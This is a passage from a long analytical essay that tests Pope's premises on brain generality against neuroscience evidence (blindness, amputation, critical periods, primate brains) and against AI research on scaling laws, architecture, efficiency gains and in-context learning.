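Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, accept the three conditions as a reasonable standard for reorganisation in the strict sense, but doubt that unmasking can explain responses so closely tied to particular tasks. Language, arithmetic and the control of attention activate partly different areas of blind people's visual cortex, a pattern that a general signal of effort would not obviously produce. Blind people whose visual cortex responds more strongly to language also tend to do better on grammar tests. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues still do not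 claim that anyone has conclusively shown a new computation, and they use "functional reorganisation" only in a looser, descriptive sense.

Bedny's later position is less sweeping than the stem-cell comparison suggests. *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent* (Saccone, Tian and Bedny, 2024) argues that inborn long-range connections limit which functions a region can take on, and that experience determines which of these develops. Makin and Krakauer also think that connections set the limits, so the remaining disagreement is about how wide those limits are.

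Scans of babies can show how the brain is connected near the start of life. Tian, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks*, compared brain scans of 475 infants, most about two weeks old, with scans of 30 blind and 50 sighted adults. They measured how closely activity in different regions rose and fell together while people rested. In sighted adults, activity in visual cortex was more strongly correlated with activity in the regions for hearing, touch and movement than with activity in prefrontal cortex. In blind adults, the reverse was true.

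Outside the primary visual cortex, the infants' overall pattern of links was closer to that of blind adults (a correlation of 0.72) than to that of sighted adults (0.52). In the primary visual cortex, the infants fell between the two groups. Sight therefore seems to weaken links between visual and prefrontal cortex that are present soon after birth. This supports Makin and Krakauer on the first condition, since blind people's visual cortex may be using an input that everyone starts with.

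Other measurements fit Bedny's account better. In blind adults, activity in the part of visual cortex that responds to language correlates most strongly with activity in the part of prefrontal cortex that does the same, and the areas that respond to mathematics are paired in the same way. The infants had no such clear pairing, though their brains are hard to align with adult brains at that level of detail. People born blind also differ from one another. The neuroscientist Ella Striem-Amit suggests that their visual cortex may even develop "different possible uses" from person to person (Medical Xpress, 2024). A detailed genetic plan would be unlikely to produce that much variety.

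But some of the plan survives with no vision at all. Xiao and colleagues describe people born without eyes in whom matching points in neighbouring visual areas are still connected, as expected in a map of the visual field. No retinal waves ever reached their brains, so the layout must have another origin. Yudkowsky is right to the extent that the cortex is not a completely blank slate, but this doesn't show that such a layout is useful only for vision.

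### The hand map after amputation

The best-known evidence that adult brains reorganise comes from the touch region of the cortex, where neighbouring patches respond to neighbouring parts of the body. In 1991, researchers studied monkeys whose arm nerves surgeons had cut years earlier, and found that the patch that once responded to the hand now responded to touch on the face. Neuroscientists widely concluded that the face had taken over cortex that no longer received signals from the hand.

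Part of this impression may come from how researchers draw the maps. They usually label each spot with the body part that activates it most. Suppose a spot responds with a strength of 10 to the index finger, 6 to the thumb and 4 to the middle finger. Researchers would assign it to the index finger. If they numb the index finger and compare only the others, they would assign the same spot to the thumb, although its response to the thumb is still 6. Makin and Krakauer describe a study in which researchers numbed a volunteer's index finger with an injection, and the neighbouring fingers seemed to take over its area of the map. The same change appeared in scans from before the injection when the researchers left the index finger out of the comparison.

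A better test is to scan the same people before and after they lose a hand. Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, did this with three adults who were due to have an arm amputated. They scanned each person twice before the operation and at intervals afterwards, with the last scan at six months for one, a year and a half for another and five years for the third. During the scans, the participants moved their fingers, lips and toes. After the operation, they moved the fingers of their phantom hand, which all three could still feel.

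The hand map hardly changed. At six months, the activity pattern for each phantom finger had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.91 with the pattern for the real finger before the operation. The researchers also trained a program to tell the fingers apart from the early scans, then tested it on each person's last scan. Its accuracy was about 90, 67 and 89 per cent, well above chance each time. The lowest score came from the participant with the longest gap, who had also had trouble moving the hand before losing it. There was no sign that the lip area had spread into the hand area, either in these participants or in 26 people who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier.

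These results are hard to reconcile with a large takeover of the hand region, but they cover only three adults, and Makin is one of the paper's authors. The participants were also still trying to move the missing hand, and Schone and colleagues suggest that commands from elsewhere in the brain may have preserved the map. They mention that other researchers have found remapping in children. The hand region no longer received signals from the skin but was still in use, so amputation in adulthood is a milder test than blindness from birth.

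### Recovery from early brain damage

When brain tissue itself is lost, an ability survives only if another region takes over. Young children can recover language very well, but in adults a large injury to the left hemisphere often causes lasting trouble with speaking and understanding.

A 2022 study by Elissa Newport and colleagues compared teenagers and young adults who had had a stroke around the time of birth with their healthy siblings. The strokes had damaged the left-hemisphere areas that normally process sentences. The survivors understood sentences as well as their siblings did, and were equally good at recognising emotion in a voice, which normally depends on the right hemisphere. They did worse on some tests unrelated to language. Almost all of them now processed sentences in the right hemisphere, in the areas that mirror the usual ones on the left.

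A hemisphere that has to do the work of both does less well at some tasks. In the same year, Michael Granovetter and colleagues tested people who had one working hemisphere because surgeons had removed or disconnected the other in childhood, usually to treat epilepsy. The left hemisphere normally does more to recognise words, and the right does more to recognise faces. The patients averaged more than 80 per cent correct on both words and faces, whichever hemisphere they had kept, but scored significantly below people with two working hemispheres.

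The location of recovered language suggests that only some parts of the cortex can take it over. Makin and Krakauer point out that the right hemisphere already plays some part in language, and that damage to it can also hold back a child's language. On their account, early injury strengthens this weaker role, which was there from the start. They add that recovery from strokes around birth is generally poor, and that most of these children have lifelong disabilities. If any healthy region could take on any function, their outlook should be much better. This is a strong argument against a fully flexible cortex, though large strokes also destroy the wiring that would carry signals to a replacement region.

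Memory is an even clearer exception. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people with early damage to the hippocampus, a structure beneath the cortex that helps to store new memories. They had learned to read and acquired a good deal of general knowledge, but no other part of the brain had taken over the role of the hippocampus as they grew up, and they could not reliably remember what they had done that day.

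### Critical periods and restored sight

Age matters in most of these cases. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one eye of newborn kittens sewn shut for several months. When they reopened the eye, the kittens could barely see with it, and nearly all the neurons they tested in the visual cortex responded only to the other eye. The same treatment had far less effect on adult cats. Neuroscientists use the term critical period for a time early in life when experience has an unusually strong effect on a brain system.

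Makin and Krakauer note that most of these neurons respond to both eyes in a normal cat, so the open eye's existing connections only had to strengthen. Competition between the eyes seems to play a part. *Anatomical and Functional Impacts of Congenital Bilateral Visual Deprivation* reports that closing one eye early in life harms that eye's vision more than closing both does.

Language also has a critical period, or at least a gradual one. Bedny writes that deaf children who grow up without access to a sign language are less proficient in grammar as a result. She also writes that the use of a sensory region changes greatly only in people who lack that sense from birth. Xiao and colleagues, however, report that people who go blind as adults have weaker responses to speech and mathematics in the visual cortex than people who went blind early, but that some of their responses to sounds change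 in much the same way.

Makin and Krakauer's most striking evidence comes from children born with dense cataracts that were removed as late as age 12. The children could see something immediately, whereas new signals from the eyes should have been useless, at least at first, if other functions had taken over their visual cortex. They even experienced the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines like railway tracks make one of two equal bars look longer. Similarly, children born deaf can learn to understand speech through cochlear implants, and they do best if they get the implant in their first year.

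Restored sight can remain impaired, however. In 2003 Ione Fine and colleagues described a man who had lost his vision at the age of three and regained it at 43. He could see colour, movement and simple shapes, but had great difficulty recognising faces and objects. Tests more than ten years later found little improvement. His visual cortex had kept enough of its original organisation to process basic features, but a decade of looking at faces didn't teach him to recognise them well. This is a serious problem for the idea that the brain can learn from whatever input it receives.

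Neural networks can have critical periods too. In a 2019 paper, Alessandro Achille and colleagues trained networks on blurred pictures before switching to sharp ones. If the blurred stage lasted too long, the networks never matched those trained only on sharp pictures, even after much more training. Critical periods may therefore result from learning by gradual adjustment, and not only from biology. Engineers, however, can start again with a new network, which is impossible with a person's brain.

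Bedny points out that people keep learning new faces, facts and words throughout life. Practice may explain some abilities attributed to rewired brains. Blind people tend to have a finer sense of touch than sighted people, but in one study sighted volunteers closed the gap after up to four days of training.

### Broad but hard to rewrite

Makin and Krakauer reject the idea that the brain repurposes regions after the loss of a sense, which is what Pope claims if taken literally. They are probably right about adults and about the brain's maps of the body. The visual cortex of people born blind is the hardest case for their view, and the evidence that it helps process language is good enough to leave the question open.

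Their own explanation supports much of Pope's argument that evolution produced fairly general equipment. If auditory cortex can process pictures, and a region that recognises shapes can do so by touch, then these regions perform operations that are useful well beyond the task that shaped them. Bock and Fine (2014), in *Anatomical and functional plasticity in early blind individuals*, suggest a machine-learning model that fits this picture, called a mixture of experts. A gate sends each problem to whichever of several small networks handles it best, and that network then gets even better at similar problems. Networks that start out slightly different can develop very different specialities, depending on which problems the system receives.

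The other half of the explanation, that experience can only strengthen what a region could already do, supports Yudkowsky. If that is right, a person who meets a problem that suits no existing region has to use whichever region suits it best. But Makin and Krakauer do not say how wide a range of problems the existing operations cover. Even if no region ever gains a new operation, the existing ones could be enough for nearly everything people want to do.

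Yudkowsky said that people lack the equipment for programming. In 2020 two teams, one of which included Bedny, scanned programmers as they read code. Both found that the programmers mainly used a network of frontal and parietal regions that people also use for logic and other demanding problems, and used the language regions much less. Ordinary reading also reuses older circuits, which evolved for recognising objects. So programmers seem to understand code with general-purpose regions that evolved long before computers, rather than by developing a new sense for it. Pope would expect a broad learner to cope this way. But those regions also have to handle every other difficult problem, and they depend on a working memory that holds only a few items. A network with the right layout for code could plausibly do much better, and a person can't acquire that layout by practice.

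## How much of AI progress comes from scale and how much from design

Pope's third premise is that deep-learning systems improve more through scaling than through other changes. The premise depends partly on how much engineers gain by changing a network's layout, which they can do whenever they like. Since Pope stated it in early 2023, researchers have tried several ways of measuring how much scale, data and design each contribute.

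### What ten times more buys

Researchers describe the benefits of scaling with an equation called a scaling law, which they fit to the results of many training runs. The best-known version is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. $E$ is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the extra error from a finite model and finite data.

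Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published this formula in 2022. Two years earlier, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had advised developers to put most of any extra computing power into larger models. Hoffmann's team found that model and data should grow at the same rate. The advice was sound, but some of the constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and found a poor fit, which one of the original researchers traced to a fitting program that had stopped too early. The faulty constants implied about 70 tokens for each parameter, although Hoffmann's team had trained its own model, Chinchilla, on 20. The corrected ones imply about 20:

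$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

The table applies this to a model with a billion parameters. Because the loss $L$ is a logarithm, $e^L$ is easier to interpret. Predicting the next token is as hard for the model as choosing among $e^L$ equally likely tokens.

| Parameters | Tokens | Error from model size | Error from data | Loss | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
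| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.53 | 12.6 |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 0.160 | 0.356 | 2.33 | 10.3 |
| 1 billion | 200 billion | 0.357 | 0.153 | 2.33 | 10.3 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.13 | 8.4 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 1.82 | 6.2 |

Using ten times the parameters, or ten times the data, takes about ten times the computation. Either change cuts the matching term in the loss by a little more than half and leaves the other unchanged. With unlimited text, a billion-parameter model would get no lower than a loss of 2.17, slightly worse than a ten-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens.

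The formula assumes that extra parameters help just as much when data is scarce as when it is plentiful. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, show that this is wrong. In real training runs, increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the two separate gains would suggest. They raise the sum of the two terms to a power $k$, which they fit to the data:

$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k}$$

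On their own runs, this correction reduced the error in forecasting the largest models from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent. On another group's runs, it reduced the error only from 2.5 to 2.3 per cent, though forecasts for less extreme cases improved more. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, also found that a formula of this type fitted two newer designs better than the simple sum. The correction matters to anyone planning a large training run, but in both versions more parameters and more data always help, with diminishing returns.

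### One design for many kinds of data

Pope's main evidence that architecture matters little is the range of data that the transformer can handle. In 2021 Kevin Lu and colleagues seemed to find stronger evidence, but their result depended on the learning rates they used. They took a transformer trained on text, froze all but about 0.1 per cent of its parameters and trained the rest on unrelated tasks, such as classifying small pictures. It did about as well as a transformer trained entirely on each task. Later that year, Danielle Rothermel and colleagues repeated the comparison with better-chosen learning rates and found that training on text still helped, but only if all the parameters could then change.

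A 2023 result from Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind has held up better. They scaled up a convolutional network, an older type of image network with built-in detectors for local patterns. With a similar amount of computation, it recognised pictures about as accurately as the transformers that had largely replaced such networks.

A network's built-in assumptions help most when data is limited. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) compares image networks by how closely their activity resembles that of the visual areas in primate brains. Convolutional networks resembled the brain fairly well before any training. Designs with weaker built-in assumptions needed much more data to catch up, but training on large datasets reduced the differences.

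This partly supports Pope, since several good designs can reach similar performance with enough data. But the designs in these comparisons had already survived years of competition, so we can't conclude that an arbitrary design would do as well.

### Designs that gain more from scale

A better design can improve a scaling law by lowering $A$ or increasing the exponent $\alpha$. Halving $A$ has the same effect as making the model about seven times larger ($2^{1/0.3478} \approx 7.3$), whatever its size. Increasing $\alpha$ gives an advantage that grows with the model, so small experiments can easily miss it.

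In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared ten designs by training more than 100 language models with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. The ordinary transformer often wasn't the best design for a given amount of computation, but it improved fastest as models grew. The Performer, a variant meant to process long texts with less computation, reduced its loss by only 2.7 per cent when it grew from about 220 million to 740 million parameters, compared with 8.4 per cent for the ordinary transformer. Equal loss also didn't guarantee equal ability, since some designs predicted text well but did badly on language tests afterwards.

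Tay and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, so some were probably too large or too small for the amount of training data. Their finding still contradicts the idea that architecture doesn't matter. But it does little to support Yudkowsky's view, because the design that scaled best was the standard, general-purpose one.

#### From LSTMs to transformers

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares transformers with LSTMs, an earlier design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. If this trend is extended to the large training runs of 2023, the switch to transformers reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 350. Hoffmann's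 advice on balancing model and data contributes a further factor of 3.7, and the other changes the paper counts contribute 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors come to about 3,400.

Both of the larger factors grow with scale, and together they make up 88 per cent of the total gain, measured logarithmically because the gains multiply. Refinements to the transformer since 2017 barely changed how it scales, and most of them reduced computation by less than half. So one change of architecture, the transformer, contributed a great deal to AI progress, mainly because developers then scaled it up.

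The exact numbers are uncertain. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM results stop at about 1/100,000 of the scale of the 2023 training runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes an earlier total of 6,930 from the same research, about twice the current one. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning might have helped LSTMs, which few researchers have tried to scale.

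#### Built-in rules

The clearest case for building knowledge into a network comes from chemistry. When a molecule turns, the forces on its atoms turn with it. Engineers can build this rule into a network or let the network learn it from examples. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found that networks with the rule built in had better scaling exponents, so their lead widened as computation increased. This goes against the common view that a large enough network can learn such rules for itself. But this rule is exact and physicists already knew it, and nobody has found a similar one for writing software.

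Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the exponents for language models hardly depend on architecture. They derive an exponent of one third for both model size and data from general features of these networks, such as the function that turns scores into probabilities. That value is close to the corrected values of 0.35 and 0.37. If they are right, different designs and datasets would change only the coefficients $A$ and $B$. They also estimate that a transformer's width-to-depth ratio can range from about 20 to 180 while adding less than 5 per cent to the avoidable part of the loss.

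They present this as a hypothesis, and the evidence is mixed. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) lists some studies that found that exponents depend on architecture and others that found them mostly stable. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), exponents seem to depend more on the data than on the details of a design, but current theory only partly explains this and doesn't yet cover transformers. These results could be reconciled if small changes to a good design affect only the coefficients, while a change as large as the one from LSTMs to transformers can also affect the exponents.

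#### The hybrids of 2026

The transformer itself has changed since Pope wrote, and human designers, at least, are still finding better architectures. Its attention layers, where tokens draw on one another, need a lot of computation for long texts, so many newer models replace most of them with layers that need less. Wang and colleagues call such hybrids mainstream. One of their two reference designs, Qwen3.5, has three layers that update a running memory for every full attention layer. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that a model with this pattern makes better use of both data and computation than a pure transformer across a range of sizes. A running memory is also the central idea of the LSTM, so evidently that idea could still be developed further when engineers abandoned the original version.

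### How fast efficiency improves

Researchers usually measure progress in design by how much less computation a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. A gain of 3× a year means this year's methods need a third of the computation last year's did. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho collects estimates from his own two studies and from others by Aaron Scher and by Parker Whitfill and colleagues. All of these studies infer progress from models that developers have already released.

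In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe (the architecture and training settings) and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They then trained small models on combinations of the two.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Reported range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× |
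| Ho and colleagues, 2025 (main method) | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher, 2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | 2.1× | Sensitive to the LSTM exponent |
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |

The last range is narrow because it covers only the noise in one experiment. Patel and Han warn that their models were too small to benefit from many of the improvements. Ho's best guess is 10× a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the rate is between 2× and 50×, though he says his estimate might vary from day to day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2× to 6×. Efficiency has almost certainly improved quickly, but the rate is uncertain by a factor of several.

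#### Why scale and design are hard to separate

Better methods and larger budgets arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. Ho's first study assumed that every laboratory was equally efficient at any given time. Whitfill has argued that this assumption is false and that the real rate of progress could therefore be as much as nine times lower.

The answer also depends on which design is used as the starting point. Suppose that a developer trains the same modern transformer every year with a growing budget. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63 per cent a year, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer doesn't rise at all. The comparison with the LSTM therefore shows rapid algorithmic progress even though the developer has invented nothing.

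Gains also overlap, so any division of the credit is somewhat arbitrary. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the savings from individual changes, they got a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together saved only a factor of 7.9. Data and design seem to overlap too. Patel and Han credit better data with a gain of 12× over the six years and better recipes with 3.7×, which would multiply to 44×. But their estimate for the two combined is 1.57× a year, or only about 15× over the same period.

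Better data also complicates Pope's premise. The improvement Patel and Han measured came largely from filtering web pages more carefully, which is neither a new architecture nor simply more data. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that this is typical, though it also describes bigger architectural changes at leading laboratories than in previous years. A small model can also learn from a larger one's output, which makes it look very efficient if nobody counts the computation that went into the larger model.

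Finally, some improvements save little computation but make larger training runs possible. Patel and Han point out that large runs can become unstable or run out of memory, and that much research on model design has gone into preventing this. The benefits of this work barely show up in experiments on small models.

#### The best models

The case for scale looks stronger for leading models. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed the scores of 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They attribute 80 to 90 per cent of frontier models' performance to computation. The best-performing models used nearly 5,000 times as much computation at the end of the period as at the start, while improvements shared across the industry had the same effect as only a 7.5-fold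 increase in computation.

Across all 809 models, computation explained only about a third of the differences in scores, and one company could train two models that differed more than fortyfold in efficiency. Design and data matter a great deal for building a good small model. The analysis also assumes that better methods help by the same factor at every scale, so if the transformer makes extra computation more productive, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the analysis counts that benefit as an effect of computation. Pope was probably right that scaling produced most of the visible progress, but the same spending would have produced much less without the transformer.

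### Learning from practice and longer reasoning

The top model in that analysis was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, it was widely seen as a disappointment and added to doubts that further scaling of this kind was worth the cost. By then, developers were already getting large gains in another way.

Developers first train a model to predict text, as before. Then they give it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics exercises or programming tasks with tests, and use reinforcement learning to make successful attempts more likely. These models also write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, so they use more computation on each question. OpenAI released the first well-known example, o1, in September 2024, eighteen months after Pope's post.

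Neither $N$ nor $D$ in the scaling law measures these changes. Epoch AI cites an estimate that, on science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models gained about as much as they would have from ten times the original training computation. Scores on such tests typically rise by a fairly steady amount each time the reasoning gets ten times longer, so longer reasoning is another form of scaling with diminishing returns. Ho also notes that AI systems improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training computation.

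This counts against a literal reading of Pope's premise, which mentioned only larger models and more data. He listed letting language models teach themselves to program through practice among the approaches that mostly hadn't worked well, and a version of that is now central to the field. But the new methods needed scale to succeed. Reinforcement learning works by rewarding successes, so a model must sometimes succeed in order to learn, and Ho thinks that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. Developers also applied this training to transformers much like the existing ones, as Pope's view of simple, general architectures would predict.

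Reasoning for longer doesn't change the model. A model that writes out its steps resembles a person who takes more time and uses a notebook, but it still falls short of the mind Yudkowsky describes, which can reprogram itself.

### Human brains and other primate brains

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's work supports Pope's claim that people mainly have a larger primate brain. She counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension and counting the cell nuclei in small samples. In 2009 she and her colleagues reported that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cortex. The count came from only four men, but it is close to the number expected for a primate brain of that weight.

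Larger rodent species have bigger, more spread-out neurons, so a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons weighs about 35 times as much. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons weighs only about 11 times as much. A rodent would need a brain of roughly 35 kilograms to hold the 86 billion neurons found in a human brain. The primate brain design scales better than the rodent one, much as transformers scale better than LSTMs, and humans have the largest brain of that design.

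Neuron numbers aren't enough by themselves, however. In 2014 researchers estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the part that makes up most of the human cortex. That is more than twice the human figure, which came from a different counting method. A person's cortex has only two or three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, which has perhaps 7 billion. In the corrected scaling law, tripling a model's parameters cuts the error due to its size by only about a third. Brains may follow a different law, or a small reduction in error may make a large difference to ability. If neither is true, something besides neuron count has to explain why, of these three species, only humans can build aircraft.

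#### Genes, wiring and growth

People have several genes that other living apes lack, and some of them make the brain bigger. In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues put one, ARHGAP11B, into marmoset fetuses, which then grew a larger and more folded neocortex. Another human-specific gene, SRGAP2C, makes synapses mature more slowly and increases their number. In 2021 Ewoud Schmidt and colleagues reported that mice with this gene had more connections between cortical areas and were better at learning to tell textures apart. So at least one human-specific gene seems to change how well a cortex learns, not just how large it grows.

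Human brains are also wired differently from those of other primates. In 2008 James Rilling and colleagues found that the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres linking frontal areas involved in speech with the temporal lobe, reaches much further into the temporal lobe in people than in chimpanzees or macaques. Researchers disagree about whether the prefrontal cortex makes up a larger share of the cortex in people. One team counted neurons and found that it holds about 8 per cent of the cortical total in both people and other primates. Another team, which measured volume and drew the region's boundaries differently, found that its share is larger in people.

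Human brains take unusually long to mature. Nerve fibres in the cortex gain a fatty coating that speeds up their signals. This process ends around sexual maturity in chimpanzees but continues into the late twenties in people. The slower schedule probably gives people more time to learn while their brains are still easy to change. In scaling-law terms, it would increase $D$ as well as $N$.

Behaviour also suggests that human evolution did more than raise every ability equally. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to two-and-a-half-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but much better at learning a solution by watching somebody else. This fits the idea that selection gave people a specific bias towards learning from each other, which gives them access to far more data.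 It doesn't show that adults think about objects the way chimpanzees do, because small children are far from their adult abilities.

Pope is right about neuron counts, and his claim is a plausible but unproven explanation of human ability. Extra neurons, more connections, a longer childhood and a talent for imitation would all help with learning in general, so the known differences don't look much like special-purpose modules for hunting or throwing.

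### Limits on brains that machines don't share

If scale explains much of what people can do, biology limits them severely. The human brain is about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest. A baby's head has to fit through the pelvis, and a working life lasts a few decades. Human ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used to train the largest AI models grows about fivefold a year, so it triples in about eight months. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms together multiply effective computing power by about ten each year.

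People can overcome some of their limits by working together. The members of a research institute have far more neurons between them than any one person has, but they can exchange ideas only as fast as they can talk and read. The parts of a large neural network exchange information much faster, so adding neurons to one learner has a different effect from adding more learners.

A scaling law has no special point at human-level performance. The remaining error $E$ depends on how unpredictable text is, and people's prediction error is far above it. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to predict the next token in ordinary web text, and they did worse than even fairly small language models. Larger models have continued to improve since then. Predicting text is only one skill, and one that people rarely practise, but on this measure models passed human performance with no sign of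 slowing down at that level.

Progress could still slow for other reasons. With Liu and Gore's exponents, halving the avoidable part of the loss takes 64 times as much computation, or about two and a half years at fivefold annual growth. Spending can't increase at that rate indefinitely. Mertens and colleagues expect progress at the frontier to slow if that growth in spending stops, and Gundlach and colleagues add that efficiency gains would slow too, since the most valuable ones depend on scale. The timing would depend on chips, electricity, money and the supply of useful data. Of these, only data is obviously connected to human ability, because so much of it is human writing.

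Pope used the scaling premise to argue that people are less specialised than Yudkowsky thinks. But the same premise makes a ceiling at human level less likely, since a machine that learns in a similar way isn't limited to the size of a human brain.

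## How far a change of training data changes what can be learned

Pope's fourth premise is that people can make up for a largely fixed learning process by choosing what they learn from. He thinks machines depend on their data in the same way. If he is right, a learner that can't do something usually lacks the right examples. When a problem falls outside its examples, a learner might treat it as the closest problem it already knows, or it might have acquired a way of learning that also works on new problems. In small, controlled experiments, networks have done both, depending on how varied their training was.

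### From familiar tasks to new ones

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers to estimate a linear rule from noisy examples. Each task had a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. The network received pairs consisting of an input $x$, also eight numbers, and an output

$$y = w \cdot x + \text{noise}$$

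and had to predict the output for the next input. Its weights stayed fixed during a task, so it could find out about the hidden numbers only from the examples in front of it. Researchers call this in-context learning. The team varied the number of different hidden lists in the training data, up to about a million, and in the main comparison kept the total at 128 million training sequences.

The two possible outcomes are easier to see with one hidden number instead of eight. Suppose that a network has trained only on lines with slopes of 1 and 3, and now receives the points (1, 2.5) and (2, 5), which lie on a line with a slope of 2.5. The best strategy for its training data is to give each familiar slope $w_i$ a weight that shrinks as its squared errors grow:

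$$\text{weight of } w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i x_j)^2\right)$$

With the experiment's noise level, $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, the slope of 3 gets nearly 500 million times as much weight as the slope of 1. The network would be practically certain of the wrong answer, and further points on the line would only make it more certain. A learner prepared for any slope would use ridge regression, a standard statistical method:

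$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_j x_j y_j}{\sum_j x_j^2 + \sigma^2} = \frac{12.5}{5.25} \approx 2.4$$

More points bring this estimate closer to 2.5.

When the training data contained up to about 64 tasks, the transformers used the first strategy, doing as well as possible on familiar tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks they moved towards ridge regression, crossing a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Just below the threshold, extra examples of the same tasks pushed the network back towards specialising in those tasks. Above it, extra examples made the network better at new tasks, even though it could have lowered its training error further by specialising in the ones it had seen.

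The threshold number of tasks roughly doubled each time the hidden list doubled in length, from 8 numbers to 16 and then to 32, whereas the number of lists needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially with length. A smaller network needed only $2^{11}$ to $2^{12}$ tasks to cross the threshold, perhaps because it had less room to memorise. So a bigger model isn't automatically a broader learner, and may need more varied data to become one.

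Raventós and colleagues describe the new tasks as "fundamentally new", which seems too strong. Every test task was still a linear rule whose hidden numbers came from the same bell curve as those of the training tasks. The network learned a whole family of problems from a sample of them. The experiment didn't test whether it could handle another family, such as curves, where ridge regression on the raw inputs would also fail.

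Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, had already tried a harder version. They made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by randomly mixing the pixels together and shuffling the ten labels differently for each task. The network therefore had to work out from examples which label meant "seven". With few tasks, it memorised them all. With more, it learned to recognise which training task it was facing. When trained on at least $2^{13}$ (8,192) tasks, a large enough network could learn new ones, including some made from other collections of pictures.

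The table shows its accuracy after 99 labelled examples. Guessing would score about 10 per cent. The last column is for a rival network whose designers built in more structure.

| Pictures in the test | Transformer trained on digit tasks | Ordinary gradient descent | Network with more built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 73.7% | 70.3% | 79.0% |
| Clothing | 62.2% | 50.8% | 68.5% |
| Japanese characters | 53.4% | 37.9% | 54.7% |
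| Small colour photographs | 19.4% | 14.8% | 24.1% |
| House numbers in photographs | 14.6% | 10.2% | 17.5% |

The transformer, trained only on digits, had acquired a learning method that also worked on clothing. With 99 examples, this method did better than gradient descent, the kind of method that had trained the transformer. It was barely better than guessing on photographs. An LSTM trained the same way reached only 25 per cent on digits. Kirsch and colleagues found that this kind of learning was limited more by how much information a network could carry from one example to the next than by its number of parameters.

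These results complicate the distinction between changing the data and changing the learning process, which both Pope and his critics rely on. More varied data was enough to give a network a new way of learning. Something similar happens in animals. In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys hundreds of problems in which one of two objects hid a piece of food. They solved the first few slowly, but after about 300 they were nearly always right on the second try. People presumably also acquire new ways of learning when they study statistics or learn how to run an experiment. Pope may therefore have conceded too much when he said that people can't change their learning process much, although these new ways of learning still run on the same brain.

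### Data from outside human experience

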